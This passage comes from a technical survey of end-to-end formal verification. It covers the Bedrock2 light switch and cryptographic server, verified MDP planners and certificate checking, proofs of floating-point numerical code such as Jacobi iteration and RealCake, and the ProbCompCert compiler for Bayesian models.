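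The language's semantics defines a relation exec(c, s, P), which holds if command c, started in state s, never fails and ends in a state satisfying P whatever the devices return. Because this relation covers all outcomes, the compiler proof does not need CompCert's extra argument from determinism. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, Erbsen credits this style of semantics with greatly simplifying the compiler proofs.

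Bedrock2 has no recursive functions, because its developers always want a proof that the program will not run out of stack space. CompCert's proof assumes that this never happens, while CakeML's theorem allows it. The only infinite loop Bedrock2 allows is the outermost one, which calls the same function forever.

For that loop, the compiler's theorem supplies an invariant of the RISC-V machine. The invariant holds at the start, every instruction preserves it, and it implies that the trace so far is allowed. It requires the machine to be a finite number of steps away from a state that matches the source program at the end of an iteration, because in the middle of one the registers and memory may match nothing in the source. The number of steps depends on the input, so the definition has to follow each possible input separately. For example, if N returns 7, the code skips the store and the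 iteration ends sooner.

The next part of the proof is the instruction-set model, which defines what each RISC-V instruction does. Bourgeat and colleagues wrote it in about 3,000 lines of Haskell and used a tool to translate most of it into Coq. The version for the light switch omits interrupts, virtual memory and floating-point arithmetic. It treats any instruction that needs a missing feature as a failure, and the compiler's theorem guarantees that compiled code never fails. An agent built on this proof would therefore have to store its action values as integers.

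The processor has a four-stage pipeline, so unlike Silver, it starts new instructions before earlier ones have finished. Its designers wrote it in Kami, a hardware description language inside Coq. Kami came with its own definition of RISC-V, designed for hardware proofs, and the team proved that it matches the one the compiler uses.

### Interfaces that drop out

Let ISA(C) be the traces that the instruction-set model allows for machine code C, and Proc(C) the traces that the processor design can produce when it runs C. The software proofs establish ISA(C) ⊆ T for the light switch's code, and the processor proof establishes Proc(C) ⊆ ISA(C). Together they give

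Proc(C) ⊆ T,

which does not mention the instruction-set model. As Bourgeat and colleagues point out, someone who wants to know what the device does no longer has to check whether compiler and processor interpret RISC-V in the same way.

One RISC-V jump instruction adds two numbers to get its target address, then clears the lowest bit of the sum. Suppose the model of RISC-V left out the clearing. A processor that followed the official manual could not be proved correct against the model. If the designers changed the processor to match the model, it would no longer be a true RISC-V processor, but the light switch would still work because its compiler relies on the same mistake. By contrast, two teams working from separate models could each finish a valid proof and still produce parts that don't work together. The seL4 proof and CompCert, for instance, define pointers differently.

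Erbsen's thesis turns this into a method for building systems. He recommends that developers specify each interface in the proof assistant, verify both the component that provides it and the component that uses it, and then state a final theorem that mentions no internal interface. He recommends this because a correct specification of a single component is very hard to write in isolation.

People can also extend a system built this way without redoing its proofs. Some small processors have no multiplication circuit and raise an exception when a program tries to multiply. Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala wrote a handler for this exception, partly in a C-like language and partly in assembly, and proved it correct down to its machine code. With the handler installed, the processor behaves like one that has the circuit. The proof uses the compiler's correctness theorem, but the final theorem is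 only about RISC-V machines.

### What remains assumed

The developers did not verify the Ethernet card. Because the program's proof covers every value a device load can return, a faulty card can't make the program violate T. But the card could report a command that nobody sent, and the device would then turn on the light, as its specification allows. The card connects through a serial link and can't write to the processor's memory, so the proof doesn't need seL4's assumption about direct memory access.

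A card's manufacturer normally supplies the datasheet that describes how to operate it. According to the abstract of a talk at the seL4 Summit (2026), these datasheets are often incorrect or incomplete. Murphy, Rizaldi and colleagues (2025) propose deriving a device's formal specification from its Verilog code and proving that the two agree. They have done this for an open-source controller for I2C, another kind of serial link. The method requires the Verilog, which makers of commercial chips rarely publish. Drivers are also becoming easier to verify. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) reports a proof of a fast Ethernet driver written in Pancake, the low-level language from the CakeML project, with much of the proof completed by automatic solvers.

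The chain also stops short of the physical circuit. Unverified tools translate the Kami design into Bluespec, another hardware language, then into Verilog, and then into an FPGA configuration. CakeML's theorem for Silver extends down to the Verilog. Users of the light switch must also trust Coq's checker, the definition of T, the relay and the bulb. The log records the order of events but not their times, so T can't require the light to respond within a second.

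### A server that checks who is asking

The light switch accepts a valid command from anyone. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (2024), Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues verified a successor that changes one bit of state only when a network message passes a check based on public-key cryptography. They believe it is the first verification of a full software stack that models both network input and output.

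Verifying a system that includes cryptography requires very different kinds of reasoning. The team verified some libraries as mathematical functions, others as C-like programs and others as machine code, using methods ranging from computer algebra to interactive proof. Every result is a theorem in Coq, so the trusted computing base includes no compiler and no verification tool except Coq's proof checker. The specification defines the elliptic-curve calculations mathematically, but it is a further cryptographic assumption that an attacker can't forge a message.

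Unlike the light switch's theorem, the server's theorem rules out a program that stops responding. The light switch's invariant covers only the trace so far, so it rules out wrong actions but would still hold if the processor froze before its first load. According to Erbsen's thesis, the server's machine code will "always eventually satisfy a trace predicate". The proof also includes fixed limits on memory use.

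In another respect the server's theorem covers less, because it ends at machine code and not at a processor design, so the instruction-set model returns to the trusted computing base. In *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V*, Kan and Ertel (2026) object that nobody has verified the translation of this model from Haskell to Coq, so an error there could undermine any proof that relies on it. Bourgeat and colleagues ran the standard RISC-V tests on the Haskell original and booted Linux in a simulator built from it, which is some evidence that the original is sound. Kan and Ertel avoid the translation by writing their own model directly in Coq, but so far their hardware proof covers only a processor's arithmetic unit.

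### Effort and speed

Erbsen calls the work in his thesis, which includes both systems, a "several-year, several-person" exploration. That is too vague to give a figure in person-years, although the light-switch paper has five authors and the server paper has seven. The 2024 paper reports that productivity varied widely with the combination of tool and task, so Erbsen and colleagues recommend only some of their methods for future work.

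The system is slower because its parts are simple. The published list of compiler steps contains no optimisations, so the compiled code will run more slowly than GCC's optimised code on the same processor. This is acceptable for a device that reads occasional packets.

### How much of an agent this is

The light switch's observations are packets, and its actions are changes to the light. T fixes its policy, the rule for which action follows which observation. An agent that ends its planning with `best` could have a specification of the same form. Its allowed traces would consist of loads that return the action values q[0] to q[n−1], followed by store(M, r), where M is the motor's address and q[r] is at least as large as every other value. One theorem would then cover the sensor readings, the choice and the motor command, down to the processor design.

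The light switch has no model of the world. It never predicts what turning on the light will do, because T already specifies the right response to every packet. It does not learn either, although trace specifications allow learning. T restricts whole traces, so it could require each action to depend on everything the device has read so far, for example through a running average updated after every reading.

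Uncertainty is harder to express with a set of traces, which only separates allowed behaviour from forbidden behaviour. The proof must hold for every possible input, however improbable. A requirement that a robot reach its goal nine times out of ten concerns the probabilities of traces, so it can't be written as a set T.

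## Planning code: verified solvers for Markov decision processes

Unlike the light switch's specification, the models that planners use often include probabilities. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and the probability of each possible next state. The planner looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible on average.

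Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and the agent has two actions in each state:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | fast | 1.9 | working or broken, with probability 0.5 each |
| working | slow | 0.5 | working |
| broken | repair | −1 | working |
| broken | wait | 0 | broken |

Most planners for MDPs use a discount factor g, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The value of a policy in a state s is the average, over everything that may happen from s onwards, of

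r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + …

where rᵢ is the reward after i steps. The optimal value v\*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s.

The Bellman operator T turns any estimate v of these values into a new one by looking one step ahead:

(Tv)(s) = the maximum over actions a of r(s, a) + g · Σₜ P(t | s, a) · v(t).

The maximised expression is the action value q[a], so the planner picks an action in each state by running `best` on these values. The optimal value is the only function that T leaves unchanged. With g = 0.9, the machine's optimal values are 10 when working and 8 when broken. In the working state, "fast" gives 1.9 + 0.9 · (0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 8) = 10 and "slow" gives 9.5. In the broken state, "repair" gives −1 + 0.9 · 10 = 8 and "wait" gives 7.2.

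### A cheap check for any answer

Write ‖v − w‖ for the largest difference between v and w in any state. If two estimates differ by at most d, their averages over next states also differ by at most d. Discounting shrinks the difference to g·d, and taking a maximum can't increase it. So ‖Tv − Tw‖ ≤ g·‖v − w‖, and therefore

‖v − v\*‖ ≤ ‖v − Tv‖ + ‖Tv − Tv\*‖ ≤ ‖v − Tv‖ + g·‖v − v\*‖.

Rearranging gives a bound on the error of any estimate:

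‖v − v\*‖ ≤ ‖Tv − v‖ / (1 − g).

The residual, ‖Tv − v‖, can be computed with one application of T, without knowing v\*. If the proposed values for the machine are 10.1 and 8.1, applying T gives 10.09 and 8.09, so the residual is 0.01 and the error is at most 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. The error here is exactly 0.1, so no smaller bound would hold for every estimate. The bound can also be much larger than the error: for the values 9.99 and 8.01, the residual is 0.019 and the bound is 0.19, but the error is only 0.01.

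If an agent picks the best action in each state according to v, its policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2g/(1 − g) times the residual. For the first proposal, this bound is 0.18. The factor of 2 arises because v may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the optimal one.

### Four verified methods and a gap in a textbook

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, proved four ways of computing a policy correct in Isabelle/HOL:

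- **Value iteration** applies T repeatedly until the residual is small enough. For the machine, starting from zero, the residual falls below 0.01 after 43 rounds.
- **Policy iteration** computes the exact value of a policy by solving a system of linear equations, then improves the policy and repeats. If it starts with "slow" and "wait", it switches to "repair" in the first round and to "fast" in the second, and then has the optimal policy.
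- **Modified policy iteration** replaces the exact solution with a few cheap approximation steps between improvements.
- **Splitting methods** rearrange the equations behind value iteration. The best known is Gauss-Seidel, which uses each new estimate as soon as it is available. After one round on the machine it has 1.9 and 0.71, while value iteration has 1.9 and 0.

They also verified a method for problems with a fixed number of steps.

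The top of this proof chain is the definition of a policy's value, which no other theorem checks. Earlier formalisations began with a formula that is convenient for proofs. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz began with the textbook definition, an average over infinite sequences of states and actions, and proved that the formula agrees with it. Their theorem also compares the computed policy with every other policy, including those that remember the past or choose at random. They proved that every finite MDP has a policy that always takes the same action in the same state and is as good as any of these.

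Formalising the Gauss-Seidel method revealed a gap in the proof in Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook. The proof needs one policy that is best in every state at once, and Puterman assumed that such a policy exists without proving it. Its existence is easy to prove for the ordinary operator T, because the choice in one state doesn't affect the new estimate for another. In the Gauss-Seidel method, however, the new estimate for "broken" uses the new estimate for "working", which depends on the action chosen there.

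Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved it by going through the states in order. The action in a state can't change the estimates of earlier states, and higher estimates for earlier states can only raise the later ones, since probabilities are never negative. So a policy that is best for all states before s stays best when one adds the best action in s. The textbook also lacked a proof that the final policy is close to optimal. To prove this, they had to change the algorithm's last step to choose actions with a Gauss-Seidel update instead of an ordinary one.

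### From theorem to program

The verified algorithms start as mathematical functions that cannot be run efficiently. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz first replaced the MDP's rewards and probabilities with finite maps. They then implemented the maps as an array with one entry per state, where each entry holds a balanced tree from actions to rewards and next states. The proofs depend only on the operations of a map, so a programmer can swap one data structure for another without redoing the proofs. Isabelle's code generator then translates the result into Standard ML.

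The verified programs store numbers as exact fractions, so there is no rounding error, but the fractions get longer as the programs run. For the machine, the first three estimates of the working state's value are 1.9, 2.755 and 3.45925. By round 43 the estimate has 85 digits after the decimal point. A separate version of the programs uses floating-point numbers and has no guarantee.

The benchmarks came from the 2018 International Planning Competition, with a limit of four hours and 4 GB of memory per problem. Added up over all ten problem types, the programs solved this many of the 47 problems:

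| Method | PRISM, an unverified tool using floating point | Verified, exact fractions | Same algorithm, floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 35 | 24 | 41 |
| Gauss-Seidel | 35 | 19 | 41 |
| Policy iteration | 35 | 14 | 22 |
| Modified policy iteration | 35 | 27 | 42 |

The verified algorithms and data structures are therefore competitive, and most of the slowdown comes from exact arithmetic. Gauss-Seidel slows down more than value iteration because its fractions already grow within a single round. PRISM's lead in policy iteration comes instead from evaluating policies approximately, without solving the equations exactly.

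### Fast code first, verified code last

The residual bound holds for any v, however it was computed. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz used this to combine speed with a guarantee. An unverified Rust program does the iterations in floating-point arithmetic, and the verified program starts from the result. It applies the operator once with exact fractions and returns the policy if the residual is small enough.

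This is certificate checking, with v as its own certificate. The theorem holds however wrong the Rust program is. Suppose a bug made it return 10.1 and 3 for the machine. One exact step gives 9.59 and 8.09, so the residual is 5.09 and the verified program keeps iterating. A bug in the Rust program can slow the solver down but can't make it return a bad policy. Unlike with `best`, checking an answer takes much less computation than finding it. For the machine, finding the values takes 43 rounds and checking them takes one.

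The better of two versions of this hybrid solved 40 of the 47 problems, against 24 for exact value iteration alone, and was comparable in speed to unverified programs.

### Problems too large for a table

These programs store one number per state, and the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no variable. Factored MDPs avoid a full table of transition probabilities by describing separately how each variable changes. In a ring of computers, for example, whether a computer works in the next step depends only on its own state and that of the computer before it. For four computers, four small tables replace a 16-by-16 table.

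Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024), in *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, verified an algorithm by Guestrin and colleagues for such problems. It approximates the value as a weighted sum of simple functions, such as one that is 1 when computer 3 works and 0 otherwise. Each round has three parts:

1. Find the weights that best match the current policy's value.
2. Build a policy that picks the best action according to these weights, as a list of rules such as "if computers 1 and 2 are broken, restart computer 1".
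3. Compute the residual over all states.

The last part must find a maximum over exponentially many states without listing them. For example, to maximise f(x, y) + h(y, z), the program can first compute the best x for each y, which leaves a function of only y and z. It removes the other variables the same way, one at a time.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also did the refinement in stages. They first proved the whole algorithm correct, assuming that each part meets a stated specification. They then proved that particular algorithms meet those specifications, replaced sets and functions with efficient data structures, and exported the result as Scala code. About two thirds of the 20,000 lines deal with code generation. In the process they found a dependency missing from one of the original definitions. They also found that the algorithm must give some variables distinct names so that separate sets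 of constraints don't interfere, a point the original paper did not discuss.

Finding the weights means solving a linear program, which minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints. An unverified solver produces an answer and a solution to a related "dual" problem, and a verified checker examines its output. Any dual solution sets a limit on how good an answer to the original problem can be, so an answer that reaches that limit is optimal. As with CompCert's external algorithms, the proof assumes that the solver is deterministic. The solver used here is deterministic, and the program never compares two of its answers.

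On the ring, the program handled 19 computers, or about half a million states, in 92 seconds, 30 of them in the solver. The last linear program had 79,978 constraints. The solver failed to find an exact solution for 18 or 20 computers. The theorem is also weaker than for small MDPs. Once the weights stop changing, the distance from the optimum is at most 2g/(1 − g) times the residual, or 18 times with g = 0.9. The residual is not guaranteed to be small, because the optimal value may not be close to any weighted sum of the chosen functions.

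Neither project reports person-years. The first has about 13,000 lines of definitions and proofs. At CompCert's rate, each would have taken about one person-year, but both rely on large existing libraries for probability and linear algebra.

### Planning without a discount

When the discount factor g is 1, the residual bound divides by zero. This happens when the aim is to reach a goal eventually, as with a robot that must arrive nine times out of ten. Value iteration can then stop too early with an arbitrarily wrong result, because successive estimates may be close to each other but still far from the true probability.

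Interval iteration solves this by computing two estimates, one that starts below the true probabilities and one that starts above them. The operator keeps the first from rising above the true probabilities and the second from falling below them. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, verified a floating-point version that rounds the lower estimate down and the upper one up. The theorem guarantees that the true probabilities lie between the two results, but not that the results come close together. In experiments, the results did come close together on all 49 problems, which had between one million and 100 million states, and the verified code was as fast as the unverified code it replaced.

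Certificates also work for MDP solvers. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) checks an upper bound x by testing that Tx ≤ x in every state. Lower bounds need more evidence. If a robot can only circle in a corridor forever, the equation for that state is x = x, which holds for the false value 1 as well as for 0, the true probability of reaching the goal. The certificate therefore includes a distance to the goal for each state, and the checker confirms that this distance is finite wherever x is positive.

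They computed valid certificates for 396 of 447 problems. Ordinary floating-point iteration often produced invalid certificates because rounding errors slightly violated the inequality, so they adjusted the rounding and smoothed the updates. Checking the certificates also exposed bugs in the code they had added to Storm, an established tool for analysing MDPs.

### Where the chain ends, and a route through CakeML

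The proofs for the discounted solvers cover only functions in Isabelle. Users must still trust the code generator, the ML compiler, its run-time system (which manages memory and computes with very large integers), and the program that reads the MDP from a file. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) lists nearly the same trusted components for a related tool: Isabelle's kernel, the code generator, the MLton compiler, the hardware and run-time system, the parser, and the step that expands general actions into concrete ones.

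The theorem for the floating-point solver covers lower-level code, in LLVM, an intermediate language to which compilers translate C, Rust and other languages. It does not cover the translation from LLVM to machine code or the code that converts the MDP's probabilities to floating point. It also assumes that the MDP was prepared correctly.

None of these projects continues through CakeML, but much of what they would need exists. The verified translation from Isabelle/HOL to CakeML by Hupel and Nipkow could replace the code generator, and CakeML's compiler, evaluated inside HOL4 as in its bootstrapping, could produce the machine code. The remaining work would include:

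- **Data structures.** Isabelle's code generator typically maps arrays and integers to the target language's own versions without proof. Each such replacement would need a theorem.
- **Two proof assistants.** The planner's theorem is in Isabelle/HOL and the compiler's is in HOL4, which is the same kind of obstacle as between seL4 and CompCert.
- **Input.** The program that reads the MDP needs a specification and a proof.
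- **Memory.** Growing fractions make CakeML's allowance for running out of memory a practical concern.

The hybrid makes this route more attractive because CakeML's code, which is slow on arrays, would only have to perform the last iteration. The fast program that runs before it can use any language and compiler.

### Planners for problems without chance

In classical planning, actions are deterministic, and the planner must find a sequence of them that leads to a goal. The plan itself serves as a certificate, because a checker can simulate it step by step. Abdulaziz and Lammich verified such a checker in 2018. Abdulaziz and Kurz later used about 17,500 lines to verify a planner that translates the problem into a logical formula for an unverified solver.

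A claim that no plan exists is harder to check than a plan. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability* extends the checking of such claims to temporal planning, where actions take time and may overlap. A verified translation turns the problem into a network of automata with clocks, and an unverified tool searches the network and produces a certificate, which a verified checker examines.

Work from 2026 has turned to tree search guided by heuristics, which are estimates of the remaining cost. The A\* algorithm always extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the heuristic never overestimates, the first complete plan that A\* selects is optimal, because every alternative would cost at least as much. A 2026 workshop paper verifies an A\* planner with one heuristic of this kind. *LeanPlan* (2026) lets language models write the heuristics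 but requires a proof that they never overestimate, so an incorrect one is rejected before it can produce a bad plan. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) aims for programs that solve every problem in a family. None of these papers covers Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates action values from random simulated futures. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz listed verified Monte Carlo algorithms as future work in 2023.

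### The model is an assumption

All the solver theorems assume a finite MDP with given states, probabilities and rewards, and they guarantee a policy that is close to optimal in that MDP. They also assume that the agent knows which state it is in. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz describe handling problems where the agent only partly knows its state as an important step towards verified reinforcement learning.

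A learning agent usually has to estimate the probabilities from experience. Suppose it estimates that repairs always succeed, when only one in ten does and each attempt has a reward of −1. The verified planner still returns "fast" and "repair". In the real environment, this policy has a value of about −1.4 in the working state, while "slow" would have a value of 5. The theorem still holds because it is about the agent's model.

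The residual bound also shows how an error in the model spreads. Let T′ be the Bellman operator of the learned model and T that of the real environment. Then

‖v − v\*‖ ≤ (‖T′v − v‖ + ‖Tv − T′v‖) / (1 − g),

where v\* is now the optimal value in the real environment. The planner computes the first term and can make it as small as it likes. For the machine it is 0 at the values 10 and 8. The second term is 0.8, because in the broken state the real operator gives 7.2 instead of 8. The bound is therefore 8, which is also the actual error, since a broken machine is really worth 0.

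Checks inside the planner cannot determine the second term, because computing it requires the true probabilities. An agent can estimate it from data, but the resulting guarantee depends on how the data were generated and may fail with some probability. Machine-checked convergence proofs for learning algorithms also rely on assumptions about the data. If the environment changes after the agent has learned its model, the second term can grow while the planner's check still gives a residual of zero.

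## Numerical and Bayesian inference code built on CompCert and CakeML

The verified planners either computed with exact fractions or rounded every estimate in a safe direction. Most numerical code does neither. Programmers design it for real numbers but run it on floating-point numbers, so an end-to-end proof must also relate the floating-point program to the real-number algorithm.

A floating-point format has a fixed number of digits, and the processor rounds the result of every operation to fit. In single precision, the 32-bit format common in neural networks, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the next number in the format is 16,777,218. Adding 1 twice therefore gives a different result from adding 2 once. CompCert reproduces the source program's floating-point operations exactly, including every rounding error. A compiler theorem does not address the difference between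 these rounded results and exact arithmetic.

### Rounding and the choice of an action

`best` does no arithmetic, so it adds no rounding error of its own, but the action values it compares already contain some. Suppose each stored value q̂[i] lies within e of the real value q[i]. `best` returns a position r with q̂[r] ≥ q̂[i] for every i, so

q[r] ≥ q̂[r] − e ≥ q̂[i] − e ≥ q[i] − 2e.

The chosen action is at most 2e worse than the best one. An error bound on the inference code therefore gives a slightly weaker but still useful specification for the choice.

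This argument fails if the first value is NaN, because every comparison with it is then false and the loop returns index 0. NaN can arise when exponentials in a network's last layer overflow to infinity and the layer then divides one infinity by another. A NaN in a later position does no harm because it never becomes the candidate. For the list 2, NaN, 5, the loop correctly returns index 2. Tests that only put NaN in later positions would therefore miss the fault.

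### A linear solver proved from the real numbers to C

Policy iteration evaluates a policy by solving linear equations. For the machine that can break, the policy "fast" and "repair" gives

0.55 · v(working) − 0.45 · v(broken) = 1.9
−0.9 · v(working) + v(broken) = −1.

Jacobi iteration solves the first equation for v(working) and the second for v(broken), each time using the other value from the previous round. Starting from zero, the first round gives about 3.45 and −1, and later rounds approach the solution, 10 and 8. For a general system Ax = b, one splits A into its diagonal D and the remainder N and repeats

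xₖ₊₁ = D⁻¹(b − N·xₖ).

Tekriwal, Appel and colleagues (2023) verified a C program for this method in Coq, in *Verified Correctness, Accuracy, and Convergence of a Stationary Iterative Linear Solver*. They proved that if A, b, a tolerance τ and a number of rounds k satisfy certain preconditions, the program stops within k rounds with a finite x for which ‖Ax − b‖₂ < τ, where ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

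The main precondition is that the diagonal entry in each row must be larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. The equations for a policy always satisfy it when the discount factor g is below 1. If the policy stays in a state with probability p, the diagonal entry is 1 − gp and the absolute values of the others add up to g(1 − p), so the difference is 1 − g. The other preconditions, more than a dozen, mostly rule out overflow. A program can check all the preconditions in time proportional to the number of nonzero entries.

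The chain has four links:

1. The C program computes the same results as a functional program on lists of floating-point numbers. The proof uses the Verified Software Toolchain.
2. This functional program agrees with a second one, written in the notation of a Coq library for matrices.
3. The floating-point results stay within a stated distance of the exact solution.
4. That distance becomes small enough within k rounds, and nothing overflows on the way.

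The third link connects floating-point numbers to real ones. Rounding a real number z gives z(1 + d) + c, where |d| is at most 2⁻⁵³ in double precision (the paper's worked example has half that value, which does not match its own formula). The term c matters only for extremely small numbers. Let fₖ be the largest error in any entry after k rounds. Each round multiplies the old error by at most some ρ and adds at most a small amount m of new rounding error, so

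fₖ₊₁ ≤ ρ·fₖ + m, and therefore fₖ ≤ ρᵏ·f₀ + m·(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ).

For the machine, ρ is about 0.9 and f₀ is 10. After 153 rounds the first term is below one millionth, and the second never exceeds about 10m. Rounding errors stay bounded because each round shrinks the errors from earlier rounds.

Coq proofs of such methods had previously assumed exact arithmetic. *Formalization of Asymptotic Convergence for Stationary Iterative Methods* (2022), for example, applies its convergence theorem to a 3-by-3 system over the real numbers. Other programs, such as simulations that advance in small time steps, would be inexact even without rounding, so their error bounds need another term. In a project poster by Appel (2024), one proof bounds the error of the method, another bounds the rounding error, and the triangle inequality bounds the total error by the sum of the two bounds.

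The first link was also not routine, because the C program stores only the nonzero entries of the matrix, while the functional program multiplies by all of them. Skipping 0·y makes a difference if y is infinite or NaN, because 0·y is then NaN. Tekriwal and colleagues therefore proved that the two programs either give equal finite results or both give results that aren't finite. This is enough only if the C program detects an overflow as soon as it happens. It adds up the squares of the remaining errors in a variable `s` and tests whether `s*0 == 0`, which is false if `s` is infinite or NaN. They also proved that every entry of the new x is finite whenever `s` is.

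This gives a second theorem for inputs that don't satisfy the preconditions. The program may then fail to converge, but it will not report a small remaining error for a wrong answer. The same test on each action value would protect `best` against NaN.

The published theorem covers only the C code, but CompCert can extend it to assembly because the Verified Software Toolchain uses CompCert's semantics. However, the program explicitly calls fused multiply-add, and CompCert's unproved printing stage once put that operation's arguments in the wrong order on some processors.

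Verifying about 60 lines of C for Jacobi iteration took 1,826 lines of Coq for the program and about 14,000 for accuracy and convergence. This is over 260 lines of proof per line of C, about ten times the ratio in seL4's first proof. Proving accuracy and convergence took about five person-months, with the absence of overflow taking the most time. Proving the C program correct took a couple of weeks. The proof is long because of the mathematics, and its length doesn't depend on the size of the input. In double precision, the theorem allows systems with up to 2³² unknowns. But Jacobi iteration is among the simplest methods of its kind, and Tekriwal and colleagues leave more complicated ones, such as Gauss-Seidel, to future work.

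### CakeML and error certificates

Ordinary compilers have a "fast-math" option that rearranges arithmetic as if the numbers were real. For example, they may replace x·y + z with one fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. A verified compiler that must preserve every rounding can't do this. *Verified Compilation and Optimization of Floating-Point Programs in CakeML* (Becker, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) presents RealCake, an extension that adds floating-point arithmetic to CakeML and lets programmers mark code where such changes are allowed and state how much error is acceptable.

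Their main example is a controller for a jet engine compressor, a formula with two inputs x₁ and x₂. The theorem, simplified, is:

if 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 5 and −20 ≤ x₂ ≤ 5, the machine code prints a number w with |w − r| ≤ 2⁻⁵, where r is the result of the original formula in real arithmetic.

RealCake automatically produces a theorem that relates optimised machine code directly to real-number mathematics. It combines a proof that every rewrite the optimiser made is an identity on the real numbers, a bound on the rounding error, and CakeML's compiler theorem. The rewrites happen before the ordinary compiler starts, so the compiler's existing proof, which assumes a deterministic language, still applies.

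The bound comes from a certificate. An unproved function computes an error bound for every intermediate result, and the verified checker FloVer recomputes the bounds and accepts or rejects them. For example, the controller contains the expression x₁·x₁ + 1. Write δ for 2⁻⁵³. The product lies between 0 and 25, so rounding it adds an error of at most 25δ. The sum lies between 1 and 26, so rounding it adds about 26δ more. The total is about 51δ, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. The range also rules out division by zero in a later division by this expression.

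This method works for formulas that run from top to bottom once. In a loop, the checker would add new error in every round without accounting for how the old error shrinks, and its bound would become infinite. The Jacobi proof avoids this with a theorem that ρ < 1, which people had to prove for that algorithm. Conditionals are also difficult because rounding can send the program down a different branch from the one real arithmetic would take.

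Becker and colleagues applied RealCake to 51 formulas from a standard collection. The fast-math rewrites improved performance by 3% on average and 16% at most. They also added a more ordinary optimisation, which lifts constants out of the code that uses them, and it improved performance by 83% on average. The speed gained by relaxing the arithmetic was therefore modest, and the accuracy theorem, which also holds for unoptimised formulas, is the more useful result.

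RealCake supports only double precision, while neural networks mostly use single precision or shorter formats. It supports two of CakeML's processor targets, and only one of those has fused multiply-add. The theorem covers only one evaluation of the formula. A separate argument from control theory, outside CakeML, shows that the engine stays stable as long as the error is small enough.

### A compiler for Bayesian models

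Some agents infer how their environment works by updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose the agent with the breakable machine has tried ten repairs and one has worked. In Stan, a widely used language for statistical models, it could estimate the success rate `mu` like this:

```
data { int worked[10]; }
parameters { real<lower=0.0,upper=1.0> mu; }
model {
  mu ~ uniform(0,1);
  for (i in 1:10) { worked[i] ~ bernoulli(mu); }
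}
```

The first line of the model makes all success rates equally likely beforehand. After the ten attempts, the probability density of `mu` is proportional to mu·(1 − mu)⁹, and its average is 1/6. Larger models have no such simple formula, so Stan draws samples instead. A loop holds a current value of `mu`, proposes a new one at random and compares their densities. It always accepts a value with a higher density, and accepts one with a lower density with probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the current one. For a move from 0.1 to 0.2, that probability is 0.69. In the long run the current values, including repeats after rejected proposals, follow the right distribution.

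Tassarotti and Tristan (2023), in *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language*, present ProbCompCert, a compiler for a subset of Stan that uses CompCert as its back end. The function that computes the logarithm of the density passes through three proved steps:

- The compiler replaces each `~` with code that adds a log density to a running total.
- It replaces a parameter that has limits, such as `mu`, with an unlimited one, so that the loop can propose any number.
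- It drops constants from the total, because the loop only uses differences between totals.

The last two steps change what the function returns. By the standard of CompCert's theorem they would be errors, so the compiler needs a different theorem. Let Pr(p, d, L) be the probability that program p, given data d, assigns to parameter values in a box L (a range for each parameter). Then, if p is free of undefined behaviour on d,

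Pr(C(p), d, L) = Pr(p, d, L) for every L.

The second step needs care. The loop can work with a number `u` and compute `mu = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)`, which always lies between 0 and 1. But equal steps in `u` become smaller steps in `mu` near 0 and 1, so the compiler has to multiply the density by `mu·(1 − mu)` to compensate. If it left the factor out, the program would still run and give a plausible answer, but the samples for the ten repairs would average 0.1 instead of 1/6. Tassarotti and Tristan mention a bug of this sort that slightly biased the results of almost every program in Stan versions 2.10 to 2.13 and went unnoticed for more than six months. Their own proof exposed an error in Stan's reference manual, which claimed that two ways of writing a model were always equivalent.

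The proofs treat floating-point numbers as if they were real numbers. They rely on a Coq axiom that two functions convert between the two without loss and that floating-point addition is exact. The axiom is false, since a floating-point format has finitely many values and there are infinitely many real numbers. In principle, a false axiom can be used to prove anything. Tassarotti and Tristan use it only in the steps that need it and consider accidental misuse unlikely, but they concede that their theorem does not rule out rounding errors. The Jacobi proof accounts for these errors in one algorithm, but nobody has done the same for Stan's transformations.

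Other parts of ProbCompCert that have no proof include the parser, the translation of the transformed model into one of CompCert's C-like languages, the proposal generator, and the sampling loop. The proved steps therefore don't connect to CompCert's theorem, and there is no theorem that the samples converge to the right distribution. The proposal generator is also much simpler than Stan's and needs more samples for the same accuracy. ProbCompCert handles examples adapted from Stan's user manual, but it doesn't support vectorised operations, nested arrays, or some kinds of limits on parameters.

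### Automatic verifiers on neural-network code

People guided the Jacobi and Stan proofs. Automatic software verifiers try to decide without human help whether a C program can violate a stated property, and they reason about the program's actual floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests eight of these verifiers on neural networks.

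Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 C programs, each with a property to check. The property holds for 450 of the programs and fails for the other 462. The programs range from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 weights. One property is that the activation function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows. This is true in real arithmetic but not in single precision, where the function returns 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger input 15.00000286.

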